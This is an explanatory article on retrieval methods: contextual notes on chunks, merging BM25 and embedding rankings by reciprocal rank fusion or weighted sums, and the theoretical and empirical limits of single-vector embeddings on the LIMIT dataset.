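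Besides identifying the document, the notes work as document expansion, much like docT5query's generated queries, by adding words the passage lacks. For example, one test question in Anthropic's *Contextual Retrieval Appendix II* asks for the initials of a mysterious man who offers Inspector Lestrade help in gaining custody of his sons in exchange for information on Sherlock Holmes. The right passage contains none of the words "mysterious", "custody", "exchange" or "Holmes", but its note contains all four.

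### The failure rate after each step

Anthropic measured failure as 1 minus recall@20. The test collections were code, fiction and scientific papers. These are the averages with the best embedding model Anthropic tried, Google's Gemini Text 004:

| System | Failure rate | Reduction from the first row |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Embeddings alone | 5.7% | |
| Embeddings with notes | 3.7% | 35% |
| The same, plus BM25 with notes | 2.9% | 49% |
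| The same, plus a reranker | 1.9% | 67% |

Adding the notes to the embedding index reduced the share of relevant chunks missed by 2 percentage points, the largest drop, compared with 0.8 for the BM25 index and 1.0 for the reranker. Embeddings alone found 94.3% of the relevant chunks and the full system found 98.1%, so the 67% reduction in missed chunks is a gain of 3.8 percentage points.

The table doesn't separate the benefit of BM25 from that of adding notes to the BM25 index. Anthropic reports that embeddings with BM25 beat embeddings alone. But the headline reductions are relative to embeddings alone, and many developers would otherwise have built an ordinary hybrid of BM25 and embeddings.

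Anthropic also claims that better retrieval directly improves performance on later tasks, but it reports no measurements of answers. It found that adding a generic document summary to each chunk helped very little. It reports no test of adding the document's title and section heading, which requires no language model, and no comparison of rules for merging the BM25 and embedding rankings.

### Reciprocal rank fusion

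BM25 scores and embedding similarities are on different scales. Reciprocal rank fusion (RRF) avoids this problem by using only each document's rank in each list:

$$\text{RRF}(d)=\sum_{\text{lists}}\frac{1}{c+\text{rank}(d)}$$

The constant $c$ is usually 60, and a document missing from a list scores 0 for that list. A document ranked 5th in both lists scores 1/65 + 1/65 = 0.0308, so it ranks above a document that is 1st in one list and 50th in the other, which scores 1/61 + 1/110 = 0.0255.

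At $c = 60$, first place adds 0.0164 to a document's score and tenth place adds 0.0143, so appearing in both lists matters far more than being at the top of one. A smaller constant gives top ranks more weight, and if $c$ were 3 or less, the document ranked 1st and 50th would rank higher.

Reciprocal rank fusion with the usual constant of 60 can rank an exact match too low. Suppose BM25 ranks the right article for "Error code TS-999" first and the embedding model misses it entirely. The article's score is 0.0164, slightly less than that of a document ranked 61st in both lists, so general articles about error codes, which both retrievers are likely to return, would rank above it. A reranker can correct this as long as the article is among its candidates.

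Cormack, Clarke and Büttcher (2009) introduced the rule in *Reciprocal Rank Fusion outperforms Condorcet and individual Rank Learning Methods*. They intended it only as a simple baseline for more sophisticated methods, but it outperformed them. In a pilot experiment, they merged the rankings of 30 configurations of one search engine. The merged ranking had an average precision of 0.2145 with $c = 60$, compared with 0.2016 for the best single configuration. Changing $c$ made little difference, giving 0.2072 at $c = 0$ and 0.2098 at $c = 500$.

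They then merged systems that research groups had submitted to four TREC tasks. RRF beat the best automatic system on all four, for example by 0.339 to 0.317 at the fifth TREC. It lost clearly once, by 0.283 to 0.352, to a system that used human help. CombMNZ, an older rule that adds up scores, did slightly better than RRF on one of the four tasks and on a separate benchmark.

This experiment is weak evidence for merging BM25 with one embedding model, because a bad list has half the influence when a system merges two lists, but only a thirtieth when it merges 30.

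### A weighted sum of scores

The other common rule adds the scores after putting them on the same scale:

$$s(d)=\alpha\,\tilde{s}_{\text{dense}}(d)+(1-\alpha)\,\tilde{s}_{\text{BM25}}(d)$$

The weight $\alpha$ sets how much the embedding model influences the ranking, from 0 (BM25 only) to 1 (embeddings only).

The tildes stand for normalized scores. A cosine similarity lies between −1 and 1, but BM25 scores have no upper limit and grow with the number of query words and their rarity. Suppose documents A and B have the BM25 scores from the earlier worked example, 9.46 and 7.04, and invented cosine similarities of 0.80 and 0.90. With $\alpha = 0.8$ and no normalization, A scores 2.53 and B scores 2.13. A ranks first because of its BM25 score, even though BM25 has only a fifth of the weight, and BM25's influence would be different for a longer query.

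Min-max normalization subtracts the lowest score among the candidates and divides by the range, so the candidates run from 0 to 1. If the lowest candidate scores are 0 for BM25 and 0.5 for the embeddings, the calculation becomes:

| | Document A | Document B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Normalized BM25 score | 1.00 | 0.74 |
| Normalized embedding score | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Weighted sum, α = 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
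| Weighted sum, α = 0.3 | 0.93 | 0.82 |

B now ranks first at $\alpha = 0.8$, matching the embedding model's ranking, and A ranks first whenever $\alpha$ is below about 0.51. One weakness of min-max normalization is that it always gives a retriever's best candidate a 1, even if every candidate was poor.

There are other ways to normalize, and Bruch, Gai and Ingber (2022), in *An Analysis of Fusion Functions for Hybrid Retrieval*, show that the choice matters little. Subtracting the same amount from every score can't change the order, so for a single query only the division by the range $R$ matters:

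$$\frac{\alpha}{R_{\text{dense}}}\,s_{\text{dense}}(d)+\frac{1-\alpha}{R_{\text{BM25}}}\,s_{\text{BM25}}(d)$$

Dividing by the standard deviation instead has the same effect as choosing a different $\alpha$ for that query. Across many queries this is only approximately true, but in their experiments the best $\alpha$ mostly moved up or down. They prefer to replace the lowest candidate score with the lowest possible score, which is 0 for BM25 and −1 for a cosine, because the best $\alpha$ then varied less between datasets. Skipping normalization made retrieval considerably worse on datasets that the embedding model had trained on.

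### Comparing the two rules

Bruch and colleagues merged BM25 with MiniLM, a small embedding model, on nine datasets. The first three were in MiniLM's training data. The scores are nDCG over the top 1,000 results, or the top 100 for NFCorpus and SciFact. The weighted sum uses $\alpha = 0.8$ throughout. The last column uses the best $\alpha$ for each query, which a real system has no way to determine.

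| Dataset | BM25 | MiniLM | RRF | Weighted sum | Best α per query |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MS MARCO | 0.309 | 0.441 | 0.425 | 0.454 | 0.547 |
| Natural Questions | 0.382 | 0.505 | 0.514 | 0.542 | 0.637 |
| Quora | 0.800 | 0.889 | 0.877 | 0.901 | 0.936 |
| NFCorpus | 0.268 | 0.296 | 0.312 | 0.327 | 0.371 |
| HotpotQA | 0.682 | 0.520 | 0.675 | 0.699 | 0.767 |
| FEVER | 0.689 | 0.558 | 0.721 | 0.744 | 0.814 |
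| SciFact | 0.698 | 0.681 | 0.730 | 0.753 | 0.796 |
| DBPedia | 0.415 | 0.425 | 0.489 | 0.512 | 0.553 |
| FiQA | 0.315 | 0.467 | 0.464 | 0.496 | 0.561 |

The weighted sum beat RRF and both single retrievers on every dataset. RRF was worse than the better single retriever on four of the nine datasets. The two rules found nearly the same relevant documents, so the difference was mostly in how they ranked those documents.

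Bruch and colleagues think the problem is that RRF ignores the size of the gaps between scores. In the earlier TS-999 example, the right article had a BM25 score of 10.3 and the general one 3.5, but RRF would treat them the same way if the scores were 10.3 and 10.2. To test this explanation, they built a version of RRF in which ranks change gradually with the scores. It beat ordinary RRF on all nine datasets, though usually by only about a point.

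The comparison is somewhat unfair to RRF, because $\alpha$ was tuned on the first three datasets while RRF was left at its default. But tuning RRF didn't reliably improve its score. Using separate constants for the two lists raised the score to 0.451 on MS MARCO but lowered it to 0.621 on HotpotQA.

Chauhan and Agarwal (2026) found in *The Fusion Tax* that equal weighting is a large part of the problem. Giving RRF the same 70/30 weights as their weighted sum closed 25% to 73% of the gap on the five datasets where the embedding model was clearly stronger than BM25.

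A developer with some labeled queries can therefore do better than default RRF. In Bruch and colleagues' tests, less than 5% of a dataset's training queries was enough to find a good $\alpha$. For a developer without labels, Chauhan and Agarwal's results support a weight of 0.6 or 0.7. They chose the weight for each of seven datasets using only the other six. Compared with the best weight, they lost at most 0.014 nDCG@10 on six of the datasets and 0.031 on TREC-COVID.

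### Choosing a weight for each query

The last column of the table suggests that setting the weight separately for each query could add 3 to 10 points. The obvious approach is to favor BM25 for "TS-999" and embeddings for "the program forgets my settings". Chauhan and Agarwal describe a method called DAT, in which a language model judges how well each retriever probably did. *Are LLM-Based Retrievers Worth Their Cost?* (2026) tested a version that uses only the scores and favors the retriever whose top results stand out more from the rest. On BRIGHT's reasoning queries, a fixed sum with equal weights was more consistent than this method for mid-quality embedding models.

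Chauhan and Agarwal trained a classifier to predict when merging would worsen a query's results, using 17 easily computed features such as query length, word rarity and the gap between the top two scores. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it averaged 0.63 on the dataset it was trained on and 0.59 on new ones. They also trained a similar classifier to send some queries to the embedding model alone, but it never beat the fixed weight on a new dataset.

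The same signal can predict opposite outcomes in different collections. Where embeddings were much better than BM25, a large gap between the embedding model's first and second results usually meant that merging was safe. On TREC-COVID, where the two methods were about equal, a large gap meant that merging was likely to fail. Chauhan and Agarwal tested only one classifier. A language model that reads the query might do better, but it would add a model call to every search.

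### When merging helps

Merging helps because the two retrievers return different wrong results. Both tend to find the clearly relevant documents, but BM25's wrong results share words with the query, while an embedding model's are about similar subjects. A document in both lists is therefore more likely to be relevant than one in only one list. This would explain why adding BM25 to DPR helped in the replication study, where their lists barely overlapped.

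The benefit of combining BM25 with embeddings depends on how evenly matched the retrievers are. Chauhan and Agarwal merged BM25 with five embedding models. The table shows nDCG@10 for BGE-small, an older model with 33 million parameters, and for the smallest Qwen3-Embedding. The weighted sum uses $\alpha = 0.7$.

| Dataset | BM25 | BGE-small | with RRF | with weighted sum | Qwen3 | with RRF | with weighted sum |
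| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SciFact | 0.665 | 0.720 | 0.715 | 0.731 | 0.699 | 0.716 | 0.728 |
| FiQA | 0.236 | 0.385 | 0.367 | 0.409 | 0.467 | 0.389 | 0.469 |
| NFCorpus | 0.325 | 0.337 | 0.357 | 0.355 | 0.355 | 0.360 | 0.364 |
| ArguAna | 0.414 | 0.595 | 0.555 | 0.603 | 0.674 | 0.560 | 0.638 |
| SCIDOCS | 0.158 | 0.197 | 0.195 | 0.207 | 0.227 | 0.201 | 0.225 |
| TREC-COVID | 0.656 | 0.666 | 0.801 | 0.717 | 0.892 | 0.873 | 0.897 |
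| Quora | 0.789 | 0.888 | 0.869 | 0.900 | 0.872 | 0.865 | 0.889 |

The largest gain was on TREC-COVID, where BM25 and BGE-small scored almost the same and RRF added 13.5 points. That dataset has only 50 queries, and BGE-small would have scored about 10 points higher with its recommended instruction. With Qwen3, which scored far higher than BM25, RRF lowered the score and the weighted sum added only half a point.

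With both BGE-small and Qwen3, RRF beat the embedding model alone on two of the seven datasets. The weighted sum beat it on all seven with BGE-small and on five with Qwen3. As embedding models improve, BM25 adds less to the average, at least on public benchmarks. This may not hold for searches involving a company's error codes and product names.

These averages include losses on individual queries. With BGE-small, the weighted sum was worse than embeddings alone on 8% to 21% of queries, depending on the dataset, and better on 12% to 72%. Most of the losses came from relevant documents moving down within the top ten, which matters less to a RAG system that puts all the top results in the prompt than to a person who reads only the first few. Recall@10 fell on only 1% to 7% of queries and was never lower on average.

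Adding BM25 to an existing embedding system takes little time. Chauhan and Agarwal indexed TREC-COVID for BM25 in 11.5 seconds on a desktop computer, and they estimate that embedding the same abstracts with BGE-small would take 71 minutes.

### When merging hurts

Merging BM25 and embedding results can lower accuracy when one retriever is much weaker than the other. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing the Blend*, call this the "weakest link" effect. On an argument collection with short queries, BM25 had an nDCG@10 of 0.650, their embedding model had 0.390, and RRF had 0.604. On a Chinese question-answering collection with long queries, the embedding model had 0.543, BM25 had 0.222, and RRF had 0.440. *Are LLM-Based Retrievers Worth Their Cost?* reports the same pattern on BRIGHT, where adding BM25 helped embedding models with an nDCG@10 below about 0.20 but could harm the strongest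 ones.

Merging a retriever with a weaker one can raise or lower its score. On DBPedia, Wang and colleagues merged BM25, which scored 0.565, with a learned sparse retriever that scored 0.479, and the merged ranking scored 0.608. On the same dataset, merging BM25 with the embedding model lowered the embedding model's score from 0.692 to 0.668. A developer has to measure the merged ranking to know whether merging helps.

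Merging also fails when both lists contain the same wrong document. For the DBPedia query "france second world war normandy", Wang and colleagues compared the top ten results of BM25 and the embedding model. The only document in both lists was an article on an American cemetery, which the annotators had marked irrelevant. It was third in one list and second in the other, so RRF gave it 1/63 + 1/62 = 0.0320 and put it first. A relevant article ranked first by the embedding model got only 0.0164. Two other relevant articles, on the Normandy campaign and the invasion, dropped out of the top ten. The merged list scored 0.604, compared with 0.784 for the embedding model alone.

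In this case, Wang and colleagues fixed the problem by reranking the merged candidates with a ColBERT-style comparison of individual tokens. The two missing articles moved to first and second place, and the score rose to 0.880.

A good reranker can also make the second retriever less useful. Chauhan and Agarwal reranked the top 30 candidates from BGE-small alone and from a hybrid that used a weighted sum of BGE-small and BM25 scores. After reranking, the two scored within 0.011 of each other on six of the seven datasets, and the hybrid was ahead by 0.018 on TREC-COVID. They tried only one reranker, and it made results worse on two of the datasets. A longer candidate list, like Anthropic's 150, might give different results.

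### Hybrid search in commercial products

Chauhan and Agarwal surveyed the documentation of the main search products in September 2026. Elasticsearch, OpenSearch, Azure AI Search, Weaviate, Qdrant, Pinecone, Milvus and Vespa all describe some form of hybrid retrieval. Reciprocal rank fusion is the recommended or only merging rule in Elasticsearch and Azure AI Search, and Qdrant describes it as the safe default. OpenSearch averages min-max normalized scores by default. Weaviate used to merge by rank but switched to normalized scores after running its own benchmarks. Developers who keep the default settings may therefore get noticeably different results from the same two retrievers.

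### Independent tests of Contextual Retrieval

In *Reconstructing Context*, Merola and Singh (2025) ran an early test with 50 queries and about 300 medical documents, using a small Microsoft model to write the notes. They weighted embeddings over BM25 by 4:1, as in Anthropic's sample code, because equal weights had lowered the scores. With the embedding model Jina-V3, nDCG@10 was 0.291 for plain chunks, 0.295 with notes, and 0.308 with notes, BM25 and a reranker. BM25 and the reranker without notes gave 0.288, so the notes seem to have been necessary for the improvement, but the differences are too small to mean much with 50 queries. Another embedding model, BGE-M3, scored about 0.02, which suggests that part of the setup was broken.

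*Does Document Structure Help Dense Retrieval?* (Kuehlkamp, Moreira and Rund, 2026) compares the notes with cheaper ways to add context. It uses only embeddings, on 200 Wikipedia articles and 1,585 research papers. Its version of nDCG@10 credits each part of the evidence only once.

| Chunks | Wikipedia | Research papers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed length | 0.362 | 0.098 |
| Fixed length, with generated notes | 0.391 | 0.114 |
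| Cut at section boundaries | 0.403 | 0.117 |
| Cut at section boundaries, with headings from other documents | 0.403 | 0.109 |
| Cut at section boundaries, with their own headings | 0.413 | 0.125 |

The notes helped, but cutting the text at section boundaries without adding notes helped slightly more. The headings from other documents served as a placebo, to test whether any added text would improve the embeddings. They brought no improvement, so the benefit of the real headings came from their content. A language model had worked out the sections and headings in this test, but the documents' own headings worked at least as well.

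Kuehlkamp and colleagues also measured how much evidence fits into 512 tokens when the notes count toward the limit. On both collections, chunks with notes provided less evidence within that limit than plain fixed-length chunks. A developer can avoid this by using the notes for search and leaving them out of the prompt.

In *Upgrade the Retriever First*, Mangla (2026) tested the notes in a hybrid like Anthropic's, using a 7-billion-parameter model to write them. The main measure was the percentage of evidence paragraphs found within the first 512 tokens of retrieved text, for 951 questions about research papers. When BM25 and embedding results were merged using RRF with its default settings, section headings alone scored 42.6 and Contextual Retrieval's notes scored about 46. Generated titles, summaries, keywords and questions scored 48.1, and the model could write these without reading the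 whole document each time.

But section headings with the embedding model alone scored 47.8. Adding BM25 through RRF had therefore lowered the score by about five points, and the notes recovered only part of that loss. Mangla concludes that much of the apparent benefit of generated text in the hybrid came from compensating for an untuned merging rule. When a reranker followed the hybrid, the notes and the headings performed almost equally well. Section headings with the stronger Qwen3 model also beat every version that used generated text with the default hybrid.

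This test probably underestimates the benefit of the notes in one respect, because each search covered a single paper, and notes that identify the document can't help when every candidate comes from the same one. *Beyond Chunk-Then-Embed* (2026) tested a related method, in which the surrounding text directly influences each chunk's embedding, and found that it improved search across whole collections for most ways of splitting the text into chunks. Notes should help most in a collection like the one in Anthropic's example, where many companies' filings contain nearly identical sentences, but none of these tests used such a collection.

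## LIMIT: what a single vector cannot represent

*On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Weller, Boratko and colleagues, 2025) argues that training cannot fix some of an embedding model's failures to find relevant documents, because vectors with a given number of dimensions can produce only a limited number of different result lists. The paper proves a bound on that number and introduces LIMIT, a dataset on which leading embedding models do very badly and BM25 does very well. The theorem is correct and the failures are real, but the theorem explains little of the LIMIT results.

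### The dimension bound

Suppose a collection has $n$ documents and users might want any set of $k$ of them. An embedding model can serve all these users only if, for every set, some query vector scores those $k$ documents above all the others. Weller and colleagues also require a gap between the two groups, because small differences disappear when software rounds or compresses the vectors. All vectors have length 1, and the lowest score inside the set must exceed the highest score outside it by at least $2\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is called the margin. The number of dimensions $d$ must then satisfy

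$$d \ge \frac{\log\binom{n}{k}}{\log(1+1/\gamma)}$$

where $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of different sets of $k$ documents. The proof shows that the query vectors for different sets must lie some distance apart, then counts how many of them fit into the space.

1. Take two different sets, $S$ and $T$. Since they are the same size, $S$ contains a document $i$ that is not in $T$, and $T$ contains a document $j$ that is not in $S$.
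2. The query vector $u_S$ scores $i$ at least $2\gamma$ above $j$, and $u_T$ scores $j$ at least $2\gamma$ above $i$. Adding the two inequalities gives $\langle u_S-u_T,\; v_i-v_j\rangle \ge 4\gamma$, where $v_i$ and $v_j$ are the document vectors.
3. An inner product can't exceed the product of the two vectors' lengths, and $v_i-v_j$ has a length of at most 2. So $u_S$ and $u_T$ are at least $2\gamma$ apart.
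4. Draw a ball of radius $\gamma$ around every query vector. No two balls overlap, and all of them fit inside a ball of radius $1+\gamma$ around the origin.
5. In $d$ dimensions, a ball's volume is proportional to its radius to the power $d$. The large ball therefore has room for at most $(1+1/\gamma)^d$ small ones. Every set of documents needs its own small ball, so $\binom{n}{k}\le(1+1/\gamma)^d$, and taking logarithms gives the bound.

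With a margin of 0.1, two dimensions allow at most 11² = 121 sets, which is just enough for all the pairs among 16 documents. Weller and colleagues calculated the minimum for larger collections at the same margin:

| Documents | k = 2 | k = 10 | k = 100 | k = 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 8 | 33 | 233 | 1,354 |
| 1 million | 12 | 52 | 425 | 3,296 |
| 100 million | 16 | 71 | 617 | 5,217 |

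The largest common embeddings have 4,096 dimensions, too few for the bottom right entry. But that entry assumes that every possible set of 1,000 documents is the right answer to some query. Weller and colleagues reply that users can combine conditions freely, as in a request for novels from 1849 or novels by George Sand, and that benchmarks test almost none of the combinations. QUEST, a benchmark of such queries, has 3,357 of them, while its documents form about 7 × 10⁹¹ sets of the same size as a query's answer.

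Real users won't ask for nearly that many sets either. The proof works for any list of sets of equal size, and the bound depends on the logarithm of their number. For a billion different sets at a margin of 0.1, the lower bound is only nine dimensions. The true requirement may be much higher, but this theorem can't show that. It also doesn't cover a retriever that is allowed to make a few mistakes.

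### Five dimensions without a margin

The first version of the theorem had no margin. It used the sign rank of the relevance table, which is the smallest number of dimensions that can give every relevant pair a positive score and every other pair a negative one. This turned out to be a weak requirement. S, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings*, point out that if each query has $k$ relevant documents, $2k+1$ dimensions are always enough, or five when $k=2$, however many documents there are in total. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *R^{2k} is Theoretically Large Enough for Embedding-based Top-k Retrieval*, prove that the minimum is proportional to $k$ for the other usual similarity measures too.

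A construction shows why the size of the collection doesn't matter. Each document gets a number $t$ and the vector $(t, t^2, t^3, t^4)$. The polynomial $-(t-7)^2(t-8)^2$ is 0 at 7 and 8 and negative for every other document. Its coefficients, without the constant term, form a query vector that ranks documents 7 and 8 first.

Document 6 scores only 4 points lower, while the vector entries for a collection of 46 documents run to over 4 million. Scaling the vectors to length 1, which takes a fifth dimension, makes the gap tiny. *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2026) gives a guaranteed margin for a construction of this kind, which works out to about 0.00000001 for 46 documents. Ordinary four-byte numbers can't reliably preserve a difference that small.

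Bangachev and colleagues also showed that a number of dimensions proportional to $k\log(n/k)$ is necessary and sufficient for a margin close to the largest possible in any number of dimensions. They see this as good news for embeddings, because the requirement grows only with the logarithm of the collection's size. This slow growth helps explain how DPR can search 21 million passages with only 768 numbers for each.

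### The LIMIT dataset

LIMIT has 50,000 short profiles, each with an invented name and a list of fewer than 50 things the person likes. Its 1,000 questions all have the form "Who likes quokkas?", and each has exactly two right answers. Weller and colleagues used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to generate the possible likes, then narrowed them to 1,850.

All the right answers come from the same 46 people. They form 1,035 pairs, and nearly every pair is the answer to a question. Weller and colleagues expected this pattern to be especially hard, because a model must be able to rank almost any two of the 46 profiles at the top together. A small version of the test leaves out the other 49,954 profiles. The table shows recall in percent.

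| Retriever | Dimensions | LIMIT, recall@2 | LIMIT, recall@100 | 46 profiles, recall@2 | 46 profiles, recall@20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-Embedding | 4,096 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 19.0 | 73.8 |
| E5-Mistral | 4,096 | 1.3 | 8.3 | 29.5 | 85.2 |
| Gemini Embedding | 3,072 | 1.6 | 10.0 | 33.7 | 87.9 |
| GritLM | 4,096 | 2.4 | 12.9 | 38.4 | 90.5 |
| Promptriever | 4,096 | 3.0 | 18.9 | 54.3 | 97.7 |
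| GTE-ModernColBERT | Multi-vector | 23.1 | 54.8 | 83.5 | 99.1 |
| BM25 | One per word | 85.7 | 93.6 | 97.8 | 100.0 |

No embedding model reached 20% recall@100 on the full dataset. Even on the small version, no embedding model found every correct profile, though picking 20 profiles at random would give a recall@20 of 43%. BM25's few errors probably come from liked items that share a word, such as "iced tea" and "black tea". A word-counting method that treated each liked item as a single token made no errors.

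Scores on LIMIT had no obvious relation to scores on BEIR. Of the six embedding models that Weller and colleagues compared on both, Qwen3-Embedding was the best on BEIR and the second worst on LIMIT. The two benchmarks test very different things. Weller and colleagues measured how much each question's right answers overlap with those of all the other questions, and the total averaged 28.5 on LIMIT and less than 0.6 on each of four other datasets. A company's nearest equivalent to LIMIT might be a file of customer accounts, each listing many installed modules, that staff search by naming one module.

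### LIMIT with synonyms

Weller and colleagues attribute BM25's success to its long vectors, but LIMIT's questions also repeat the exact words of the profiles. To see how much BM25 depends on this overlap, they had Gemini replace the likes in the 46 profiles with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses".

BM25 lost more than 89% of its score and did worse than most of the embedding models. Qwen3-Embedding lost 38.9%, but from a much lower starting point. BM25's vectors still had a position for every word, so their length alone doesn't explain its success on the original test. Some of the score BM25 kept may come from synonyms that shared a word with the original, such as "underwater diving" for "scuba diving".

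The test is harsher than most rewording in practice because each question contains only one informative word, which the synonyms were meant to replace.

### Does the bound explain the failures?

For pairs among 46 profiles and a margin of 0.1, the bound is log 1,035 / log 11 = 2.9, so the vectors need at least three dimensions. The full dataset has the same bound because the proof counts only the sets that users ask for, and the extra profiles add no new sets. The models that failed had 1,024 to 4,096 dimensions.

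Since the true minimum could be well above the bound, Weller and colleagues also looked for it by experiment. They gave every document and query a vector and adjusted the numbers directly, with no text or language model, so that each query's two relevant documents would rank first. For each number of dimensions, they added documents until the procedure failed, which happened at 10 documents with 4 dimensions, 42 with 11, 47 with 12 and 626 with 45. By this method, LIMIT's 46 profiles need 12 dimensions.

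Weller and colleagues fitted a curve to these results and extended it to the sizes of real embeddings. The curve predicts a breakdown at 1.7 million documents for 768 dimensions and at 250 million for 4,096. Both predictions are far outside the range of the results, which stop at 45 dimensions.

The curve also depends on the training method. Weller and colleagues used a contrastive loss like DPR's. Bangachev and colleagues repeated the experiment with a sigmoid loss, which treats each query-document pair separately as right or wrong. With this loss, the embeddings needed close to the theoretical minimum of five dimensions, almost regardless of the number of documents, and the margins were larger than with the contrastive loss. Bangachev and colleagues suggest that two right answers to the same query compete under the contrastive loss. However, the formula Weller and colleagues give adds the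 right answers together first, which should prevent this competition, so the reason for the difference is still unclear.

A simpler argument also shows that 4,096 dimensions are enough. S and colleagues note that the number of dimensions never needs to be much larger than the number of different attributes. LIMIT has only 1,850 likes, so a vector of 4,096 numbers has room for a separate position for each. A profile with 48 likes has 0.144 in those positions and 0 everywhere else, which gives a vector of length 1. The query vector for "quokkas" has 1 in the position for quokkas and 0 everywhere else. The two right profiles then score 0.144 and all the others score 0, a margin of 0.07 (half the gap).

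Weller and colleagues report that longer vectors scored higher. Promptriever's recall@100 rose from 1.8% with 256 dimensions to 18.9% with 4,096. But they made the shorter vectors by cutting off the end of the full one, which discards information unless the model was trained for it. Scores for the four models in the table with 4,096 dimensions also range from 4.8% to 18.9%, so something other than length makes a large difference. Weller and colleagues conclude that models that fail a task solvable in 12 dimensions must have other weaknesses.

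### Unfamiliar text and long lists

Weller and colleagues tested whether embedding models score poorly on LIMIT because they have rarely seen long lists of unrelated likes in training. They fine-tuned a model on about 2,000 similar examples that used other likes. Its recall@10 was still at most 2.8%, so they ruled out unfamiliar text as the cause. When they trained on the test questions themselves, recall@10 was at least 98.4%, even with 32 dimensions. A text encoder can therefore produce suitable short vectors, at least for questions it has memorized.

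S and colleagues disagree about the role of unfamiliar text, because fine-tuning raised recall@10 in their tests from about 1% to about 40%. They split LIMIT's questions at random into training and test sets, which may explain part of the difference, since the same 46 people would be the answers in both. A model that had learned only to return those 46 people in random order would have a recall@10 of 22%. Fine-tuning also cut recall@100 on MS MARCO by more than 40%. A multi-vector model improved from 40% to 98% on LIMIT and lost only about 1% on MS MARCO.

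Confusable likes also explain little of the embedding models' low recall. When S and colleagues used only unrelated nouns that the models read as single tokens as the likes, the embedding models' recall@10 rose from about 1% to 3%, while the multi-vector model's recall@2 rose from 27% to 96%.

The length of the lists is a more promising explanation. An embedding blends all 48 likes into one vector, so each contributes only a small part of the score. Among 50,000 profiles, some irrelevant ones will outscore a relevant one by chance. S and colleagues analyzed a simplified model in which likes have random vectors. The probability that a given irrelevant profile outscores the relevant one falls exponentially with $d/\ell$ for a single vector, where $\ell$ is the number of likes, and with $d/\log \ell$ for multiple vectors. For 48 likes, these ratios are $d/48$ and about $d/3.9$.

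This would help explain why Promptriever's recall@2 falls from 54.3% with 46 profiles to 3.0% with 50,000. Recall also falls as collections of ordinary text grow. When S and colleagues added about a million MS MARCO passages to SciFact, a collection of about 5,000 scientific abstracts, the embedding model's recall@10 dropped by roughly 20%.

### The query encoder as the obstacle

In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, Wikum, Mishra et al. (2026) tested whether retrieval fails because of the document vectors or the query vectors. They kept a model's document vectors unchanged and, for each query, searched directly for a vector that ranks the right documents first. The recall of these vectors shows how well the existing index could perform with a good enough query encoder.

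On LIMIT, the index allowed 100% recall, both for DistilBERT, a small model with 768 dimensions, and for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-Embedding. The models' own query vectors had a recall@2 of only 0.2% and 1.5%. The indexes also allowed over 95% recall on most of the datasets that Wikum and colleagues took from BRIGHT and BEIR. The clearest exception was TREC-COVID, where the average query has almost 500 relevant documents and the two indexes allowed only 49% and 74%. Geometry may therefore matter when a query has very many relevant documents, which fits the bound's dependence on $k$.

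These ceilings are generous because the search is given the right answers and can adjust hundreds or thousands of numbers for each query. It can therefore usually find a vector that picks out two documents, even if nothing in the question's wording would lead an encoder to that vector.

Wikum and colleagues then fine-tuned the query encoders on 70% of LIMIT's questions. Qwen3-Embedding learned those perfectly, but its recall@2 on the rest was only 6.8%. DistilBERT's was 4.5%. Guessing among the 46 people would give 4.3%, so the models may have learned little more than which 46 people to choose from. A fine-tuned multi-vector model scored 99.8%.

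After fine-tuning on BRIGHT, Qwen3-Embedding's recall was 98% on the training questions and 25% on new ones. This result is weaker evidence of a general obstacle, since each of BRIGHT's datasets provided only 53 to 135 training questions. Keeping the document vectors fixed may also have limited the gains, as it did in Sciavolino and colleagues' test on birthplaces.

Wikum and colleagues also proved that a good query encoder can exist and still be extremely hard to learn. In their artificial task, each document has a code of zeros and ones, and each digit of a query's code depends on whether the query contains an odd or even number of words from a hidden list. Changing a single word can therefore change which documents are relevant. A small neural network could compute the code, but any learner that uses only averages over the training data needs exponentially many of them to do better than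 chance.

Standard neural network training resembles such a learner under some conditions. However, an algorithm that examines individual examples can solve the task quickly, and Wikum and colleagues call the task contrived. Answering LIMIT's questions only requires looking up one word, so this proof doesn't explain why models fail on them.

### What longer vectors add

If vector length were the main limit on ordinary searches, longer vectors should steadily improve results. In *Scaling Laws for Embedding Dimension in Information Retrieval*, Killingback, Rafiee and colleagues (2026) trained 13 models with between 4 million and 1 billion parameters, each at several vector lengths between 32 and 28,672 numbers. They measured a version of the contrastive loss on new queries, where lower is better.

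On queries like those in training, the loss fell toward a floor along a power law as the vectors gained dimensions. For a BERT model with 109 million parameters, the curve fitted to MS MARCO implies that each doubling of the number of dimensions removes about three quarters of the remaining distance to the floor, so the improvements become negligible after a few doublings. Larger models had much lower floors, with 0.018 for this model compared with 0.128 for the smallest. A developer whose vectors already have several hundred dimensions would probably gain more from a larger model than from more dimensions.

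Killingback and colleagues also tested legal questions and searches for research papers, which differ from the training data. Longer vectors usually helped on these tasks, but less predictably, and sometimes made the results worse. The study used ordinary relevance labels, so it doesn't show how longer vectors would affect results on a dataset like LIMIT, where the right answers overlap heavily.

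### What multiple vectors can represent

Multi-vector models, which compare queries and documents token by token, did much better than single-vector models in all the LIMIT tests. They also store far more numbers per document, so these results alone don't show that their scoring method is better. In *Multi-Vector Embeddings are Provably More Expressive than Single Vector Embeddings*, Jayaram (2026) compared the two at equal storage and proved that single vectors sometimes need far more numbers in total to reproduce multi-vector scores to within a small error.

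However, a search engine only needs to put the right documents first, not reproduce scores. In *Retrieval Needs Multivectors*, Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) showed that single vectors of moderate length can put the right documents first even in Jayaram's example. They then found that single vectors can't do so for a different kind of query, which consists of several conditions, each of which a document can meet in several ways.

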